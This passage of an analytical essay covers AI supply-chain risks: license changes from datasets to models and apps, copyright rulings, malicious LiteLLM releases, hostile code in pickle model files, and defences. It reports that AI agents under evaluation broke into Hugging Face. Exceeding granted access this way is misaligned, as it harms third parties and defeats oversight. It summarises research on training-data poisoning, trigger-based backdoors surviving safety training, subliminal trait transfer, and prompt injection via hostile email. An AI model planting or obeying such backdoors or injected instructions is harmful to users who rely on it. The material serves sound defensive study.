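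Treating an application as downstream in the same sense as a fine-tuned model is also a problem. The researchers found applications by looking for code that loads a model by name. Such code normally downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs, so the GitHub repository contains no copy of it. Conditions on redistributing the model, like those in Apache-2.0, would then not apply to the repository, but restrictions on use, like those in OpenRAIL, would still matter to anyone who runs the program.

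The group also reported 60 conflicts to developers, choosing popular projects where changing or clarifying a license would solve the problem. Developers confirmed 11, denied nine and had not answered the other 40. Eight of the 11 now have fixes. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved model-specific licenses, three non-commercial licenses and two CC BY, which requires attribution. None was an MIT–Apache pairing or a missing license. The tool therefore finds real problems, but mostly in the part of the 52% where the upstream license has substantial conditions.

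Developers rarely raise these problems. Of 337 license discussions the group read on GitHub, six were about whether a project's license was compatible with a language model's.

### How often obligations disappear

Jewitt and colleagues used a simpler method. They put licenses into broad categories and checked whether the category changed from a dataset to a model trained on it, or from the model to an application using it. This avoids the MIT–Apache problem because MIT and Apache-2.0 both count as permissive. Their 232,270 chains connect 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

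They found that 62.3% of the chains include at least one component with no declared license. This figure includes chains in which only the final application lacks a license, so it is not the rate of laundering. In 91,067 chains, or 39%, an unlicensed component has a licensed one downstream. "No declared license" also covers labels such as "other", which can hide real terms. ImageNet-1K, a set of labeled photographs, counts as unlicensed, but its access terms limit it to non-commercial research and education. Applications that use models trained on it may therefore be ignoring a known restriction, which is a worse problem than unclear terms.

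The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model follows an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K reaches 1,709 applications, and The Pile, a large text collection, reaches 2,139. Clarifying the license terms of a few dozen datasets would resolve more of these cases than asking thousands of developers to check their own licenses.

Jewitt and colleagues then looked at the 87,639 chains in which every component had a recognised license. Permissive licenses were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations was kept in under 7%, including share-alike terms, which were kept in 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%). Model-specific terms were mostly dropped at the last step. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a license that bans certain uses, and 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it don't carry that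 license.

The contrast is less informative than it looks. Most developers choose MIT or Apache-2.0 whatever they are building on, so permissive labels would usually carry over even if nobody read the upstream license. A component can also keep a permissive label without meeting the license's obligations. In an earlier audit, the same group found that more than 96% of permissively labeled components lacked the full license text that their licenses require. The figures do show that developers pay little attention to upstream terms when they choose a license.

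Counting chains also gives popular models a lot of weight. MiniLM's 21 datasets and 1,656 applications could produce up to 34,776 chains, about 15% of the total. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. Developers who disclose their data may be more careful about licenses than others, or their violations may just be easier to detect.

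License changes between base models and fine-tuned models are less common. Laufer and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's license differed from its base model's in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. The changes tended to be toward less restrictive licenses. Google's Gemma license, for example, bans some uses and requires distributors to pass on the agreement. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different license, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT. The researchers ordered the 20 most common licenses so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier license to a later one. The Gemma and Llama licenses were mostly near the start of this order, and Creative Commons and GPL licenses were near the end.

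One non-commercial license, CC BY-NC-SA, comes after both MIT and Apache-2.0, so the order doesn't run consistently from restrictive to permissive. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of enforcement. That is plausible, but some developers may not know that the parent's terms apply to them. These license changes are more worrying than a repository's choice of MIT, because a fine-tuned model usually contains an altered version of its parent's weights, which its publisher is distributing.

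### Does a dataset's license reach the model?

Calling a dropped share-alike license "laundering" assumes that the license should have carried over to the model. Share-alike terms apply to adaptations, so they bind a model's publisher only if the model is legally an adaptation of its training data. Creative Commons licenses also don't restrict uses that the law already allows without permission, such as fair use in the United States. If training is fair use, a developer there can train on share-alike text without accepting the license's conditions.

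A German ruling supports the view that a model can contain copies of its training data. GEMA, a music rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided that memorising the lyrics in a model was reproduction under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that this first-instance judgment was not yet final.

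The High Court in London took the opposite view that month in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" because they store learned patterns and not the works. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025).

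The two rulings, which The Decoder describes as directly contradictory, probably do conflict on the law, but the facts also differed. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics without deceptive prompting, whereas the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. A model could thus count as a copy of the few works it has memorised without being a copy of everything in its training data. No license label can express that, and an auditor would have to test the model to find out which works it has memorised. American courts haven't settled the question either. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Taylor Wessing compares with the Munich case, the court treated memorisation as evidence of possible market harm and didn't analyse whether the weights were copies.

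Whether developers own copyright in the weights matters for every license they attach to a model. The argument for ownership is that people choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and these choices shape the weights. The argument against it is that an automated process, not a person, sets the value of each weight. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, although that case was about an AI-generated picture.

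If weights have no copyright protection, a model license works only as a contract. It could bind a company that accepted the terms before downloading the model, but probably not someone who got the file from a third party. This would weaken model-specific licenses the most, since their bans on particular uses depend on binding every later user.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the source of the data

The largest payment so far depended on how a developer got its data. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), AI companies could train on books they had bought legally. Anthropic had downloaded millions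 of books from pirate websites.

The company settled for $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The agreement pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists several appeals since then, including two by law firms over fees and one by an author who objected to, among other things, the exclusion of books without registered copyrights. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement sets no precedent, so other courts can still disagree with Alsup about training.

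A license audit would be little help when the person who labeled a dataset had no right to license it. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT label from someone who had no such right. Jewitt and colleagues use it as an example of a dataset with no valid license, but their method relies on labels and would have classed it as permissive. Bo Wang and colleagues' rules would flag no conflict between Books3 and a model with an MIT license, though they do flag models trained on CC0 data. To cover this risk, an audit would need a record of where the developer got each dataset and whether that source had the right to supply it.

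Jewitt and colleagues also argue that applications inherit legal risk from datasets like Books3. The settlement is not evidence for this, because Anthropic is paying all of it and the case didn't decide whether companies building on Claude were liable.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A dispute in March 2026 involved a license on the weights themselves. After Cursor, an AI programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model, users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2.

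The license applied regardless of that share, because it also covers derivative works. cozypet quotes its main condition in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, which is that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface. Cursor's maker had reported annualised revenue of more than $1 billion the previous November, but the interface showed only "Composer 2". The license is otherwise the MIT license, so a tool that classed it as MIT would have missed the one condition in dispute.

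The argument ended without a lawsuit. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement like this can replace the terms of a public license, and outsiders comparing license labels cannot tell that it exists. In November 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Cursor had told two US House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, citing geopolitical risk.

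## Security faults and how far they spread

A security fault can do damage as soon as somebody runs the component, whereas a license conflict does little harm until somebody enforces the terms. In the agenda, Wang and colleagues argue that a fault anywhere in the supply chain can set off "a chain reaction, affecting all downstream elements". Their main example is a hardware flaw that compromises a model during training and, through the model, affects many applications. They cite a flaw in NVIDIA's DGX A100 servers that could have let an attacker install a lasting backdoor, but they cite no case in which such a flaw reached a model.

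The claim assumes that faults are common upstream, that reuse carries them downstream, and that the people downstream don't stop them. On the weak reading, one faulty component directly harms many users. On the strict reading, faults multiply, so that each faulty component makes at least one other component faulty on average. If the harm is mostly direct, removing one component prevents most of it, but if the fault multiplies, somebody has to find all the copies.

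The evidence differs for programming errors in tools, hostile code in model files, and harmful behaviour that models learn from their training data.

### Programming errors in tools and applications

For their 2025 study *SoK*, Wang and colleagues looked for reported vulnerabilities in 567 popular LLM projects on GitHub. They searched public databases, security companies' reports and huntr, a website that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Two researchers labelled each report by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They identified 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

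| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Share | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 37 | 7.0% | indexing systems (21) |
| Model | 226 | 42.7% | logging and operations platforms (124) |
| Application | 266 | 50.3% | apps and front ends (210) |

"Model" here means the software for training, running and monitoring models, not the models themselves. Half the flaws are in applications, at the downstream end of the chain. A flaw in a chat interface endangers the people who install it, but other developers build little on it. The 263 flaws in the other two layers are better evidence that faults are common upstream. MLflow, a widely used platform for tracking training experiments, had 44 of them.

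The counts also depend on where people looked. About two-thirds of the reports the group labelled came from huntr, and four projects account for a third of the final 529. The 492 projects with no recorded flaws may be safer, or bounty hunters may have ignored them. The figures cover those two years and don't show how secure the same projects are now.

Most of the causes are familiar from web software. In 130 cases, an attacker could supply a file path that led outside the intended folder. Only 28 cases came from trusting a model's output too much.

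Fixes were available for 300 of the vulnerabilities (56.7%). Of these fixes, 24 (8%) didn't work, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. For example, LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, ran code that a model had written. The first fix rejected code containing certain patterns, but a later report showed that an attacker could avoid those patterns.

Wang and colleagues didn't count how many downstream projects used the vulnerable versions. Ma and colleagues come closer to measuring this. The applications in their dataset depend directly on 6,089 library versions and indirectly on another 2,773. One application, which summarises news articles, depends on more than 20 libraries, many of them with critical vulnerabilities. Reuse carries vulnerable code into applications, although an application may never call that code.

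### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI that stole passwords and cloud credentials from computers that ran them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner in their release process. The attack spread through the same links between packages that spread programming errors.

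Estimates of its size differ. PyPI (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and the AI company FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best because it runs the registry. Download counts don't show the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

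LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious versions got about 780 a minute. From this, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs automatically fetched the newest version. Most of the rest presumably came from downstream developers who had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning they had told the installer to use a particular version. These developers therefore blocked about half of the potential spread without knowing about the attack.

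Packages that depend on LiteLLM were less well protected. Willison (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Hack* that FutureSearch found 2,337 of them, and that 88% had no version limit that would have kept the malicious releases out. A developer can pin LiteLLM in their own project and still publish a library that lets its users install the newest version. Exposure was wider than these figures show, because FutureSearch counted only packages that depend on LiteLLM directly.

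Pinning keeps out hostile releases, but it also keeps out fixes for ordinary flaws like the 529. A short delay is a better compromise. A project that waited a day before accepting new releases would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, and it would have received genuine fixes only a day late. The delay helps only if someone else checks new releases first. Thirteen users reported the LiteLLM problem to PyPI, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload.

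### Hostile code in model files

Serialization saves a model's objects from memory to a file, and deserialization loads the file and rebuilds them. Pickle, a standard Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call other functions. An attacker can therefore hide code in a model file and have it run when someone loads the file. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, is safer because it stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so the file contains no code to run.

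In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), three researchers at Adelaide University tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. Some flags concern code that could run when a user loads the model, and others concern unsafe operations while it runs or backdoors in its architecture. The researchers searched for the models' names in public code, software packages and apps hosted on Hugging Face, and used Hugging Face's metadata to find models derived from them.

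| Route | Flagged models involved | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Hosted apps | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

Flagged models spread much more through direct use than through fine-tuning. Only 43 of the 419 models derived from them are flagged, or about one for every 400 flagged models. Even if all 419 were faulty, the rate would be one for every 40. Chen and colleagues' sample suggests that publishers leave out perhaps a third of derivations, but correcting for this wouldn't bring the rate close to the one faulty derived model per flagged model that a strict chain reaction requires.

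Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 (1.5%) have a flagged one. This figure should match the 43 above, since both count flagged models with flagged parents, but both are small. The scanner may have missed faults in some parents, but most of the flagged models probably didn't inherit the problem.

Hostile code in a pickle file is separate from the model's weights. It may run on a developer's computer when they load the model, but fine-tuning software normally saves the new weights in a new file without the hostile code. The code is more likely to survive when somebody copies or repackages the original file.

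The most widely referenced flagged model, apart from test models, is lxyuan/distilbert-student, which classifies text by sentiment. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 repositories and 82 hosted apps. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, which together have 11,925 downloads, less than 2% of the original's total. Four of the 24 have moved to the safetensors format. The other 20 still use the older format, which can hold hostile code, though using it doesn't mean that they contain any. Several triggered warnings, but the hub's scanners had never checked most of the 24.

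These figures measure exposure, not attacks. The scanner's flags are automatic and may be wrong, and a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. The most-referenced flagged model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

The researchers also examined how Python programs load 289 of the flagged models. They identified 554 relevant loading paths, and in 553 of them the code did not protect against the particular fault. In 272 cases, they judged that the loading function had no safeguard against hostile code, and in another 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted checked the model's origin or compared the file with a known hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file.

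This is good evidence that downstream developers rarely stop such faults themselves, but the 261 probably overstates the danger. PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so omitting the setting is much less risky on an up-to-date installation.

Developers may also be slow to remove a faulty model. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) studied 323 projects and found model changes in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about a third as often as library changes. Projects tended to add new models and keep the old ones.

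### Faults that models learn

An attacker can also poison a model by adding text to its training data that teaches it harmful behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, the model has a backdoor. A scanner that looks for hostile code won't find the backdoor, because the fault is in the weights.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean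 text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

This is a problem for the agenda's proposal to validate datasets. If an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 remain. However, the researchers inserted the documents themselves, and a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection process. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one, such as adding security flaws to code, might take more documents. The result may also not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

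A backdoor in the weights is more likely to survive fine-tuning than hostile code in a file, because the fine-tuned model starts from those weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them, especially from the largest models.

Harmful traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

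In another version, the teacher had become harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A mathematical result in the paper helps explain why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, a small change $\Delta\theta_T$ gives the teacher its trait, and one small training step on the teacher's outputs changes the student by $\Delta\theta_S$. Under the theorem's assumptions,

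$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0$$

so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. The proof covers only a single small step, and the experiments used simple traits and students fine-tuned on nothing but the teacher's data. Mixing in other data might weaken the effect.

Someone who wants to avoid this risk needs to know which model generated a dataset and what that model's base was, but hub records seldom show this. It is also unclear how common learned faults are upstream. Ma and colleagues found that users had reported only 18 risk issues for 2,474 datasets, but users are unlikely to notice a well-hidden backdoor.

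### Who can stop a fault

Each group in the supply chain can stop some of these faults.

| Group | What it can do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | scan uploads, warn at download, block look-alike names | learned faults and well-disguised code |
| Framework makers | refuse to run code from model files by default | attacks on projects that use old versions |
| Publishers | use safetensors, sign releases, protect their accounts | faults already in the weights |
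| Users | pin exact versions, test models in isolation, keep an inventory | faults in the version they pinned |

Hubs can check a file before anyone downloads it. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories on Hugging Face. But its warnings appear on web pages, and a program that downloads a model by name doesn't display them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* recommends putting warnings or approval steps in the download functions that many frameworks share. That would reach developers who never revisit the model's page, though they might start ignoring the warnings if false alarms were frequent.

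Hubs need protection too. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can register names similar to those of popular models, take over abandoned names, or use leaked access tokens to alter an organisation's models. According to an investigation by the evaluator METR (August 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in shows that a hub can be a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it.

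OWASP recommends using models only from verifiable sources, checking signatures and file hashes, keeping an inventory of components, and having a patching policy. These measures are sensible, but hashes and signatures wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the publisher had missed. A hash from PyPI wouldn't have exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages either, because the attacker uploaded them to the official project. Signing could have helped if the developers had kept the signing key separate from their upload credentials and users had checked the signatures. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

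For learned faults, OWASP recommends testing a model against attacks in the situations where it will be used. It also warns that someone can fine-tune a model to pass published safety benchmarks while keeping a hidden trigger. Testing can find a backdoor, but a clean result is weak evidence that none exists, because the testers probably don't know the trigger.

### App stores and agent permissions

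Wang and colleagues call for better governance of stores that distribute LLM apps, including detection of malicious apps, automated compliance checks and protection for children. They cite OpenAI's GPT Store as an example, which opened in January 2024 with automated and human review.

Stores for agents' tools have often been more open. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools, in 2024, and the protocol's official registry opened in preview in September 2025. The registry prevents some impersonation by checking that a publisher controls the account or web domain in a tool's name, but it leaves security scanning to the package registries and other catalogues. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857 on ClawHub, a store for the agent program OpenClaw. OpenClaw then began scanning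 add-ons with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service.

The agenda proposes giving each agent only the access it needs. MCP's developers added authorization rules in March 2025 that let a tool require an access token with limited permissions, but supporting them is optional. Permissions can't show why an agent is using its access. An agent allowed to read and send email could forward private messages because its user asked it to, or because it followed instructions in a hostile email.

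Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent without human supervision at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted input, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that reads strangers' emails and has access to private files would need a person's approval to send a message. This limits the damage even when nobody has noticed the faulty component. But many useful tasks need all three abilities, and people who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.
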